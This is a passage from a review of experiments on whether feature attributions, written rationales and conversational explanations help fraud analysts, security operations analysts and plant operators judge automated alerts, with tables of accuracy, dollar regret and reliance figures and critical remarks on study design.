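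The errors were also artificial. Stites and colleagues took emails that a real model had classified correctly and reversed some of the verdicts, leaving the features and their weights unchanged. A real model that missed a spam email would have had different weights, which might have helped the reviewer notice the error. The finding matters most where people review everything rather than just the alerts, as factory inspectors often do.

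Trust again predicted reliance poorly. Stites and colleagues found that people with low trust in the model took longer to decide but followed its outputs as often as everyone else.

### Fraud analysts and a half-fraudulent sample

Neither of those experiments involved people who review alerts for a living, but *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three professional fraud analysts. It used real payments and the model that an online retailer already had in service. The payments had scores in the range where the model was unsure and the retailer normally asked an analyst. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then also the model's score, and finally explanations as well.

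The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter and listed the six features with the largest contributions, in green if they lowered the score and red if they raised it. TreeInterpreter follows a case down each decision tree in the model and credits each feature with the changes in the prediction at the branches where it appears.

| Analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Time per payment |
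|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

The score made the analysts faster but lowered their accuracy to about the level of guessing. Explanations seemed to recover between half and four fifths of the loss, but none of the three improvements over the score alone was statistically significant. The largest was 8.7 percentage points, and with samples of 200 and 300, chance can easily produce a difference of nine points between two groups. The analysts had also had more practice by the time they saw the explanations, which always came last.

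The three methods often gave different reasons for the same score. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. LIME used 34 of the 111 features, and one of them appeared in about 90% of its explanations. An analyst who sees the same reason on nearly every payment learns little from it about any particular payment. The analysts were also least likely to agree that LIME helped them decide faster.

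Jesus and colleagues selected the payments so that half were fraudulent, which makes the results hard to apply to a real queue. The analysts approved most payments, which leads to low accuracy when half are fraudulent and much higher accuracy when few are. If they had caught the same share of fraud and declined the same share of legitimate payments in a queue with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been 77% with data only, 72% with the score and 78% to 81% with explanations. Accuracy with explanations would then have been higher than with data alone instead of slightly lower.

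### The same analysts in a realistic queue

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024; results first circulated in 2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' normal work. They kept the same retailer, three analysts and explanation methods, but 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the real queue, and analysts could escalate a payment to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 payments that the analysts hadn't seen before.

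They also replaced accuracy as the main outcome. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved every payment would be 85% accurate, which is better than the real analysts managed in any condition. Such an analyst would be useless to the retailer. Percent dollar regret (PDR) instead measures how much revenue wrong decisions lose, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

PDR = [(β + δλ) × value of legitimate payments declined + α × value of frauds approved] / [(1 + λ) × value of all legitimate payments].

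Here λ is the future business a good customer brings, as a multiple of the current payment, and Amarasinghe and colleagues set it at 3. Declining a legitimate payment carries a 50% chance of losing the sale (β) and a 10% chance of losing the future business (δ), so it costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the payment. Approving a fraudulent payment costs three times its amount (α), which covers the refund, the lost goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues' conclusions held when they varied these values.

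Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent, and wrongly declines ten legitimate payments and approves eight frauds. The wrong declines lose $800 and the approved frauds lose $2,400, for a total of $3,200 out of a possible $34,000, or a PDR of 9.4%. The analyst's accuracy is 82%. Approving every payment would raise accuracy to 85% but also increase PDR to 13.2%.

| Analysts saw | PDR | Time per payment | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Escalated |
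|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
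| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

This time the score made the analysts both faster and more accurate. It didn't significantly improve PDR, because the analysts declined fewer legitimate payments but caught no more fraud, and missing fraud costs more than declining a legitimate payment. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve PDR, accuracy or escalation. TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, added 16 seconds per payment, and TreeInterpreter added 14. Both slowdowns were statistically significant, even after adjusting for differences between the three analysts. For the operator with 119 alerts a day, an extra 16 seconds per alert would add about half an hour of work.

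The averages include an assumed ten minutes of a senior colleague's time for every escalation, so not all of that time was reading. If these minutes were simply added on, they account for about 13 of the 51 seconds with the score alone and 19 of the 67 with TreeSHAP, and the analysts' own time rose from about 38 to 48 seconds. By the same calculation, the score saved time mostly through fewer escalations.

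The analysts performed no better with explanations, but they felt more confident. They answered "I'm sure" on 12% of payments with data only and on 24% with the score. With explanations, that share was more than ten percentage points higher still, and the analysts were somewhat more likely to rate the available information as good.

The experiment is stronger evidence that explanations didn't help much than that they did no harm. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the share that analysts caught is uncertain by roughly 11 percentage points either way, and the difference between two conditions by about 16. The fall from 49% of frauds caught with the score to 38% with TreeSHAP could therefore be due to chance or reflect a serious loss. PDR is even less certain, since a few expensive frauds can change it a lot.

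The conditions also used different payments. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that the model alone had a PDR of 16.4% on the payments in the LIME condition and 13.3% on those in the score-only condition. LIME's poor PDR may therefore be due more to its payments than to its explanations.

### Random and irrelevant reasons

The last two rows of the table are placebo explanations. One listed real features that the software picked at random. The other listed facts irrelevant to fraud, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

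PDR and accuracy were about the same with placebos as with real explanations. The irrelevant features slowed the analysts down nearly as much as the real ones, although this result was only borderline significant. The lower share of frauds caught, if real, also appeared with the placebos, so the content of the attributions can't easily explain it. One possibility is that any extra panel on the screen takes time to read and distracts from the payment. The analysts also saw the explanation conditions one after another, with the placebos last, so another possibility is that they became more willing to approve payments over the weeks of reviewing.

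The order also complicates the comparison of times. TreeSHAP came first, when explanations were new to the analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they reached the placebos, so a placebo shown first might have slowed them more.

The exception was confidence, which was about the same with placebos as with the score alone, and significantly lower than with real explanations. So neither the presence of a panel nor practice made the analysts confident, or their confidence would have stayed high to the end. They evidently noticed that the placebo reasons were bad, because they also rated the available information as worse than when they had only the raw data, even though they still had all of that data and the score.

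The sensible list of features made the analysts more confident without measurably improving their decisions. This result is harder to dismiss because they could tell the sensible list from a senseless one. But an obviously absurd placebo is a weak test of whether people will accept a plausible but wrong explanation. A better test would list features that often matter in fraud but had little effect on the score in question.

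### Eight versions of the same chart

The analysts may have gained nothing because they saw the wrong kind of attribution. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested this with the eight Shapley variants, which differ in how they fill in missing inputs. Their 37 participants made 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets: card fraud, two kinds of credit risk, income, and health risk in pregnancy. Only five were professional fraud analysts, but two thirds had experience of machine learning. Each participant also reviewed some cases without an explanation, on an otherwise identical screen.

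No variant significantly improved accuracy. Across variants, the odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times those without an explanation, and each estimate is fairly rough. For the conditional variant, which fills in missing inputs from similar past cases, the odds ratio was 0.99, with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 1.4. If reviewers were right 75% of the time without explanations, that range would correspond to 67% to 81% with them. The study is large by the standards of this research, but it could still have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

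Three variants clearly raised reviewers' confidence. Compared with no explanation, the odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.49 times as high with a baseline of average values, 1.55 times with the counterfactual variant and 1.58 times with the conditional variant. If reviewers were strongly confident about 40% of cases without explanations, an odds ratio of 1.55 would mean they were strongly confident about 51% or so with them.

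Reviewers found the clearest variant to be the one that fills in each missing input independently of the others, but it didn't significantly raise their confidence. Two of the variants they found confusing also lengthened median review times, by 16% with a baseline of zero and by 11% with the uniform variant, which fills gaps with any value in the possible range. A poor choice of variant can therefore slow reviewers down even if a good one doesn't improve their decisions.

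Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower confidence ratings when explanations were sparser, meaning that a few features accounted for most of the score. Designers often assume that reviewers prefer such explanations. Reviewers may feel surer when several reasons point the same way than when everything depends on one. However, the chart always showed the four largest contributions, so the result concerns how the score was spread among the features. It doesn't show that reviewers would prefer a chart with more features.

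### Is confidence without accuracy automation bias?

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues looked for automation bias in the gap between confidence and accuracy, and describe their finding as a critical risk of automation bias. "Risk" is the right word, because automation bias shows in behaviour, such as accepting more wrong alerts or no longer opening the raw data, and a reviewer can feel more confident while looking at the same evidence and making the same decisions.

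Unchanged accuracy doesn't rule out automation bias either. Like the analyst who reviewed 20 alerts, people who saw explanations could have corrected some mistakes and made as many new ones. To find out, researchers would need to compare how often reviewers followed wrong scores with and without explanations, but Oliveira e Silva and colleagues report accuracy for right and wrong scores together. They found that reviewers' accuracy fell sharply as the score got further from the truth. This could be because reviewers followed bad scores or because the same cases were hard for both the reviewers and the model.

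The fraud analysts provide a better test because Amarasinghe and colleagues reported each kind of decision separately. The analysts declined 17.0% of payments with the score and between 12.2% and 15.5% with explanations. If explanations had made them more willing to accept the detector's suspicions, they should have declined more payments, including legitimate ones. They also took longer with explanations and escalated no fewer payments, which suggests they were still checking.

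These analysts had less to over-rely on, though, because nearly all the payments they reviewed had middling scores. The retailer's software automatically approved payments with low scores and declined those with high ones. A middling score gives little indication of whether a payment is fraudulent. The same attributions might have more influence when a detector presents each alert as a definite finding, which gives the operator a verdict to follow.

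Ziadeh and Knoche counted nine studies of explanations that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four that didn't, experts did tasks that resembled their own work. Some studies with experts and realistic tasks did find automation bias, but their evidence was much weaker. Many of the others paid people online to make judgements in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. This fits the results of the spam experiment, where explanations encouraged people to accept some of the model's mistakes, and the experiment with fraud analysts, where explanations had no apparent effect of this kind.

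Even so, misplaced confidence could do harm later, because an analyst who feels sure has less reason to escalate a payment or make another check. These experiments were too short to show whether habits change over months. The analysts also received no feedback on their decisions during the experiment. At work, they would eventually learn of some of the frauds they had approved, which might correct their confidence, but they would hear much less about the legitimate customers they had turned away.

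*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) proposes measuring reliance on a model's output separately from reliance on its explanation. In that study, an AI agent wrote justifications for departing from a fraud classifier's verdict. Coherent justifications led to misplaced confidence, and there was no sign that they reflected better judgement. The distinction matters because people in the chocolate experiments made mistakes by trusting a box over a correct alert. No experiment has yet tested what fraud analysts do when the score is right but the attribution is misleading.

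### Why reviewers who see the data gain little

On the present evidence, feature attributions don't make reviewers noticeably more critical of alerts. They tend to slow reviewers down a little, and some versions make reviewers more confident than their results justify. Attributions most likely don't help because these reviewers already had all the information the software used to calculate them.

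Martin and colleagues tested this by training models, in place of the fraud analysts, to detect fraud from the same information the analysts had seen: 112 features of each payment, the score and, in some versions, one of the three kinds of explanation. If an explanation contained useful information that was hard to find elsewhere on the screen, the models that received it should have done better. Their PDR was 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with TreeSHAP and 10.3% with LIME, compared with 9.7% without explanations. The margins of error overlapped, so Martin and colleagues could not show that any explanation added information. But they trained each model on only 1,000 payments, so the test might have missed a small advantage.

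People don't give all 112 features equal attention, as software does, so an attribution could help an analyst by pointing to something they would have overlooked, as it did for the students who noticed a pupil's absences. But experienced analysts already know where to look. When Martin and colleagues asked three of them to rate how much each feature mattered, on a scale from 0 to 4, the features in the explanations averaged just over 2 for fraudulent payments and about 1.2 for legitimate ones. The explanations often directed analysts to information they considered only moderately useful.

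The position is different if reviewers don't see the raw data. Martin and colleagues' models did almost as well with only the score and a TreeInterpreter explanation as they did when they also had all the data (a PDR of 7.2% instead of 7.1%). They did slightly worse with TreeSHAP and much worse with LIME. Martin and colleagues suggest that an analyst might save time by reading six features instead of 112. Nobody has tested this with analysts, and part of the time saved would come from removing the data they need to check the explanation. A payment that looks suspicious on six features may look innocent once the analyst sees five years of similar orders to the same address.

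In interviews after the experiment, the analysts asked Amarasinghe and colleagues for context, such as how the highlighted features had lined up with past decisions. They also wanted the screen to use the explanation to display the relevant data, so that they wouldn't have to read a list and then search for each item. Context about past decisions would add evidence from outside the detector, while displaying the relevant data would shorten the analysts' check without replacing it.

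The Rwandan design goes some way towards the first. Next to the three SHAP contributions, each alert shows how far the account has departed from its own behaviour over the previous 30 days, and whether two other detectors also classed it as unusual. A reviewer can use the account's history to judge whether a large transfer is unusual for this customer, which a bar labelled "amount" doesn't show. The design also allows 20 minutes per alert, compared with about one minute for the retailer's analysts. In an investigation that long, the few seconds it takes to read an attribution hardly matter, and directing the reviewer to the right record could save far more time than it did in any of these experiments.

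## Written, conversational and counterfactual explanations in security monitoring

Security operations centres (SOCs) are the teams that watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Few of their analysts could spend 20 minutes on an alert. In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) report an average of 3,832 alerts a day, of which analysts ignore 62%. Spending 20 minutes on each alert would take about 160 people a full working day.

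Most security operations centres divide the work into three tiers. Tier 1 analysts triage alerts, quickly dismissing each one or passing it on. Tier 2 analysts investigate the escalated alerts by linking events across systems. Tier 3 analysts search for undetected attacks and refine the detection rules.

Designers of security monitoring systems like written explanations because a tier 1 analyst can read two sentences faster than a chart of port numbers and packet counts. These explanations are risky because a well-written sentence can sound convincing even when the system's verdict is wrong.

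### Drone alerts and loan applications

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, which describes the drone system mentioned earlier, also reports an experiment in which 57 participants audited 20 intrusion alerts, six of them wrong. Participants had no explanation, a dashboard of charts, or a conversation with a language model that drew on the same evidence. They found the conversation more useful than the dashboard, but with it they agreed with the detector more and kept fewer of their correct first judgements when the detector was wrong (a lower RSR).

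Participants who saw either kind of explanation were more accurate, but this is weak evidence that they judged the alerts better. The detector was right about 14 of the 20 alerts, so anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%. Participants without explanations scored 62%, and the other two groups could have gained most of their advantage by agreeing with the detector more often.

A bigger problem is that these figures closely match those of an earlier experiment on a different task. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge loan applications with advice from an AI system that was also right 70% of the time.

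| | No explanation | Dashboard | Language-model conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, drone alerts | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, loans | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| RSR, drone alerts | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| RSR, loans | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy, drone alerts | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy, loans | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The standard deviations and test statistics also match. Both papers give an H of 33.66 for agreement and 38.26 for RSR. H measures how far apart the groups are when everyone's scores are ranked together. Dividing H by one less than the number of people gives the share of the variation in ranks that lies between the groups.

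For RSR in the drone study, that share would be 38.26/56, or 68%. But the printed standard deviations (0.46, 0.44 and 0.29) are large compared with the gaps between the averages. If the groups were equal in size, only about 18% of the variation would be between them, and H would be about 10. The same rough calculation for the loan study, which had five groups and 306 people, gives an H of about 38. The printed values therefore fit the loan study and not the drone study.

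The drone paper doesn't cite the loan paper. Unless someone can explain why the two papers' figures match, the drone figures shouldn't count as separate evidence about security operators. That includes the finding that RSR was lower with a conversation than with a dashboard, which the loan experiment supports only for lay people judging loans.

### What fluent answers did to reliance

In the loan experiment, participants saw 11 facts about each of ten applicants, made a first judgement, and could revise it after seeing the AI's advice. Besides the three groups in the table, one group used a scripted chatbot operated by buttons, and another used a version that also compared the participant's reasons with the AI's.

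RSR fell from 0.57 without explanations to 0.29 with the dashboard, 0.23 with the scripted chatbot and 0.11 with the language model. Comparing people's reasons with the AI's hardly helped, with an RSR of 0.26. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups, and all of them scored below the 70% they would have reached by always accepting the AI's advice.

Rough estimates from the averages suggest that, without explanations, people followed about 76% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. With the language model, they followed about 87% of the right advice and 93% of the wrong advice. The conversation made people more likely to agree with the AI, and if anything they agreed slightly more often when it was wrong.

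It isn't clear how much of this came from the fluent text. The largest single drop in RSR came with the dashboard, which had no conversation. The further drop from the dashboard to the language model was statistically significant, but He and colleagues report no significant difference between the language model and the scripted chatbot. They also added the language-model group as a follow-up, outside their registered plan. Since each person saw only about three pieces of wrong advice, many RSR scores must rest on one or two decisions.

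He and colleagues also asked people which three facts had mattered most to their decision, and compared the answers with the AI's ranking from SHAP. The language-model group matched that ranking significantly worse than the other groups with explanations did, but followed the AI at least as often as any other group. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel they understand something better than they do.

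The trust questionnaire would not have shown this, because explanations raised only its scores for understandability and predictability, and the language-model group tended to score slightly below the dashboard group.

The conversation was also slow. Sessions averaged 22 minutes without explanations, 34 with the dashboard and 62 with the language model. Participants had to view at least two kinds of explanation per application, which inflates the difference, but an extra four minutes per decision would be too long for most tier 1 work.

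### Wrong verdicts in a phishing queue

A trial with working analysts gives better evidence about security, although it can't isolate the effect of the written reasons. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees report as suspicious. In the trial, 167 security analysts each judged 25 real emails. One group worked without the agent, another saw its verdicts with brief written reasons, and a third got the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an AI was involved.

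The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono added errors deliberately. Each analyst's queue included one harmless email with the verdict "malicious" and one malicious email with the verdict "not malicious". For the malicious email, he used the written reasons from a similar harmless email and made sure that nothing in them obviously contradicted the email being judged.

| The agent's verdict | What the analyst did | Without the agent | With verdict and reasons |
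|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", right | Called it malicious | 82% | 88% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Called it malicious | 48% | 54% |
| "Not malicious", right | Called it harmless | 65% | 86% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | Called it harmless | 17% | 46% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts raised far fewer false alarms about harmless emails, but they missed nearly half of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. Their ability to tell harmless from malicious emails in this part of the queue barely changed (a signal detection d′ of about 1.3 without the agent and 1.2 with it), and they mainly became more willing to call an email harmless.

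Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking them. They spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did, which supports his conclusion. However, each analyst saw only one false "malicious" verdict. With groups of 52 and 56 people, the six-point difference is consistent with a real increase of about 25 points or a decrease of 13.

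Analysts can catch some of the malicious emails that the agent has cleared, even though they mostly agree with it. This weakens his further argument that they might as well not see those emails. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the agent misses 24, in line with the 80% detection rate that Microsoft measured internally. At the rates in the table, analysts working alone would catch about 20 of those 24, and analysts who saw the agent's verdicts would catch about 13. If the agent closed the emails itself, nobody would catch any. Closing them saves a great deal of time, and an organisation may reasonably decide that this matters more than catching the missed emails.

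The written reasons may have contributed little to these results. The verdict was on the main screen, while the reasons were in a text file alongside the email's other files, and analysts may not have opened it. Bono had also told them that "not malicious" verdicts were right about 95% of the time, which gave them good reason to agree with those verdicts whatever the text said. The trial did not compare verdicts shown with and without reasons, which would settle the question.

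Practitioners have also begun to worry about missed attacks. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, all with experience of language models. The interviewees liked the models for repetitive work such as reports, but most rejected them for detecting or analysing incidents. False alarms have long been the main complaint in security operations, but the interviewees expected over-reliance to make missed attacks the larger problem as they delegated more to the models.

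### Confidence displays, written rationales and counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives an analyst something more definite to check than a general reason does. For example, "if the source address were not on a known threat list, this alert would have lower priority" shows that the alert depends on the list. If the list is out of date and the address now belongs to a harmless company, most of the evidence for the alert is gone.

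*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining the recommendations of a security copilot, an AI assistant built into security software. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives, with four alerts for each style of explanation.

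The confidence display showed the AI's certainty as bars and colours. The written rationale went from an observation to a conclusion in two or three sentences. Where possible, the counterfactual panel included sliders that let participants change an input and see how the decision changed. The combined style showed a confidence bar first, then the rationale if the participant asked for it.

| | Confidence display | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Combined |
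|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust rating (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| First judgements changed | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Participants read the written rationales fastest, and some novices accepted them uncritically. Counterfactuals were associated with better decisions but the highest workload. One would expect this trade-off if explanations help by making people check.

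The data don't justify a much stronger conclusion. With 24 people and four alerts per style, the gap between 71% and 82% is about 11 decisions out of 96. If answers varied as much as these averages suggest, the test for differences in accuracy should have given an F of about 3, which is barely significant, but Rajhans reports 18.42. An F that high would require participants to have scored almost identically within each style, which is hard to believe when each could only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

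The study also had no group without explanations, so all four styles could have been worse than no explanation. Rajhans calls the trust rating "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire and doesn't compare trust with how often the AI was right. She also doesn't give separate results for right and wrong recommendations, so although participants changed their minds most often with the combined style, it is impossible to tell how often they were right to do so.

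The combined style did best, which is also odd because it contained only the two styles that did worst. People may think harder about a rationale they have chosen to open, but chance is at least as good an explanation until someone repeats the study with more people.

The wording of a recommendation, and not only its content, may affect whether people accept it. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, had people triage a simulated stream of alerts, some of them misleading, with an AI tool that gave short explanations. Participants accepted assertive recommendations more readily than hedged ones, even when they had earlier been sceptical of the tool, and some mentioned its tone when justifying a decision. Those who noticed errors early kept overriding the tool after it had improved.

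The result about tone is plausible, but Malamas and Koutras describe it mainly in words and don't say how much acceptance rose. The result about early errors is weaker, because they compare people who met a misleading recommendation early with people who didn't, even though everyone saw the same alerts in the same order.

### Explanations that analysts did not open

All of these experiments showed explanations to people who had agreed to take part. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, tested explanations in a live security operation. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, by Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, describes how 11 analysts there handled files that a classifier had examined for malware. The team replaced an existing explanation with a chart of the ten features that had most influenced the classifier, as calculated with TreeSHAP. Software recorded whether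 analysts opened the chart.

Over 79 days, the classifier triggered 2,834 alerts, and analysts promoted 17 of them to events that needed further work. They opened the old explanation for two of the nine events before the change and the new one for two of the eight after it. A training session made no visible difference, although some analysts missed it and gave that as their reason for not using the chart. The researchers sent all 11 analysts a questionnaire about trust, and one filled it in.

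The deployment shows that explanations can easily go unread, but four opened explanations in total are too few to tell whether the chart improved decisions. The records also omit how analysts treated explanations for the 2,817 alerts they did not promote, where explanations might have saved the most time.

Part of the reason was that the chart was inside a folding menu in a second program, away from the screen where analysts recorded their decisions. But Nyre-Yu and colleagues also concluded that they had been wrong to assume that knowing how the classifier reached its verdict would help with triage. The classifier was one of several detection tools, which often gave conflicting results, and analysts could inspect a suspicious file faster than they could work out why one tool had flagged it. The analysts also seemed to trust the classifier already, and agreed with it on 15 of the 16 events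 for which it gave a definite verdict.

The people who maintain the classifier were more interested in the chart. They need to know why the classifier reached a verdict because their job includes finding its mistakes and deciding which examples to retrain it on. But the three whom the researchers interviewed wanted to see how confident the classifier was, which the chart didn't show.

### What analysts ask for

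Analysts speak more favourably of attributions in interviews than the Sandia records would suggest. In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov showed ten people who worked in or with operations centres two kinds of alert about the same type of network scan. One came from a signature, which is a hand-written rule. It fires when a single address sends more than 50 packets of a certain type in a second, and an analyst can read the rule to see exactly why it fired. The other came from a neural network and listed the three features that SHAP or LIME ranked as most important.

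Some features surprised the participants. One said that SHAP and LIME showed values they would never have thought of checking, and expected to work faster by starting with the most important values. But the group saw no advantage in analysis time for either kind of alert, and thought the neural network's alerts required more knowledge. Many also wanted to understand the model in general, as well as the reasons for a single alert, though Eriksson and Grov had assumed that only data scientists would care about that.

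Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 security professionals and interviewed 24. During triage, analysts wanted a short summary, the indicators of the attack (such as a known malicious domain), and the next steps. They paid little attention to charts of feature contributions. They wanted context from their own organisation, including how important the affected computer was and whether the user had behaved this way before. They also wanted to know how an alert related to others, because a phishing email followed by an unusual login may be a single attack. Tier 3 analysts were the ones who wanted to see how the model worked.

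Analysts use language models in much the same way when left to themselves. *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, a 2026 paper on building an AI assistant inside an operations centre, summarises an earlier study of 45 analysts who sent a model 3,090 queries over ten months. They mostly asked it to interpret low-level data and improve their writing, and made the decisions themselves. A survey of the field, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), reports that 31% of the queries were about understanding commands. An analyst who asks what an obscure line of code does wants an explanation of the evidence rather than of the detector. The answer can also be evidence against an alert, for example if the code turns out to be a routine backup.

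### Whether they ask for what helps

Requests for context match what analysts struggle with in practice. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six cases from their own operations centre, four of them false alarms and two real. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools to classify all six and explain each decision in writing.

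The 12 analysts classified 60 of the 72 cases correctly (83%), but gave a correct explanation for only 22. They did best on a scheduled security scan that had set off alarms. The centre's equipment database identified the source as a scanner, and all 12 recognised the false alarm, with eight explaining it correctly. In another case, the alarms came from traffic that a firewall rule allowed for software developers. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one could explain why.

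For the two real threats, some analysts gave as their reason only the name of the alert, or wrote that the security software had recognised the file as malicious. The same reason would apply to a false alarm, so an analyst who decides this way is following the detector, and was right here because the detector was.

Afterwards, participants often complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the equipment database, and they hadn't found it in time. An alert with the note "this address belongs to the vulnerability scanner, which runs every Tuesday" would solve that problem and include evidence that the detector may not have used.

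The study tested only 12 people in one centre, with about five minutes per case. A short answer also doesn't prove that someone failed to understand. The 83% is only 16 points above the 67% that an analyst would get by calling every case a false alarm. Still, the study measured analysts' performance, while most research on their needs relies on their stated preferences.

Participants in Rastogi and colleagues' study were also willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence, which is a riskier preference. One thought that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save effort, because analysts would learn from experience when to believe it. That works if analysts can recognize the wrong explanations. Bono's planted reasons came from real explanations of similar emails, and analysts had no sign that they were wrong.

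Recommended next steps have a similar drawback. "Isolate this computer" implies that the alert is real, so an analyst can carry out the step without deciding whether it is. Rastogi and colleagues included recommended steps in their design, which also adapts the amount of detail to the analyst's tier. They report that in a simulated test the design cut triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes per alert and workload by 18%. They don't give the number of participants or the share of wrong alerts that people accepted, so the reductions could come from analysts checking alerts faster or checking them less.

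The researchers also propose a curve in which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls with too much. The idea is reasonable, but the curve comes from scores they gave to interview statements. It describes how much analysts expect to trust an explanation, and nobody has tested whether analysts make their best decisions with the amount of explanation they trust most.

A written explanation can also mislead even when every sentence is accurate, if the software never retrieved the relevant record. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five common ways of using language models to triage alerts and found that missed attacks were strongly associated with incomplete retrieval of evidence. The paper's own system must state a conclusion, which a separate judge then reviews, applying a stricter standard of evidence before closing an alert. The share of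 attacks missed fell from 40.4% to 3.1%.

An analyst reading the finished text can't easily tell that the model didn't open a particular log. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* summarises another study, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by a model often left out critical details. A list of the records the model had checked would help, although it would be dull to read and few analysts in these interviews asked for one. It would show a tier 1 analyst in a few seconds, for example, that the model had cleared a suspicious login without looking at where the user had logged in from.

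## Explanations of sensor alarms in control rooms and spacecraft

A security analyst can dismiss an alert and open the next one, but a controller in a power plant has to keep the plant running while dealing with an alarm. The controller has to decide whether the alarm is real, find its cause and choose a response, often before the next alarm arrives.

Unlike a picture of a circuit board, sensor readings keep changing while someone checks them. A bearing at 80 °C may be fine if it has been that hot all week, but alarming if it was at 60 °C ten minutes ago. Operators also know things about their plant that no sensor records. At the Boxberg power plant in Germany, a field operator told Dix and colleagues that someone standing in front of an engine can hear that it is running strangely, which is impossible from the control room.

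### How operators look for a cause

In *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues describe how ten operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants investigate changes in the Kappa value, a measure of how much lignin remains in the wood pulp. The operators try to keep this value close to a target of about 30. When it drifts, they plot the related variables on one chart and look back over as much as eight hours for anything unusual. If nothing stands out, they look for a similar period weeks, months or even a year earlier and see what worked then.

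A list of the sensors with the largest shares of the anomaly score helps with only part of this search, because it leaves out the order of events. Suppose a pump's cooling water slows at 2:00, its bearing starts to heat up at 2:05, and the alarm goes off at 2:20. By then the bearing temperature may have the largest share, so a bar chart would list it first. Curves on a shared time axis would show that the water slowed before the bearing heated up. That wouldn't prove the slower flow caused the heating, but it would give the operator a good reason to check the cooling system.

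In a nuclear control room, the operator also has to match the cause to a written procedure. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a screen designed for this stage. The screen shows the most likely diagnosis, and the operator can open a list of other candidates with a confidence level for each. Other panels show which variables support the diagnosis, whether the plant meets the conditions for starting the matching procedure, and how much time remains before the reactor shuts down automatically.

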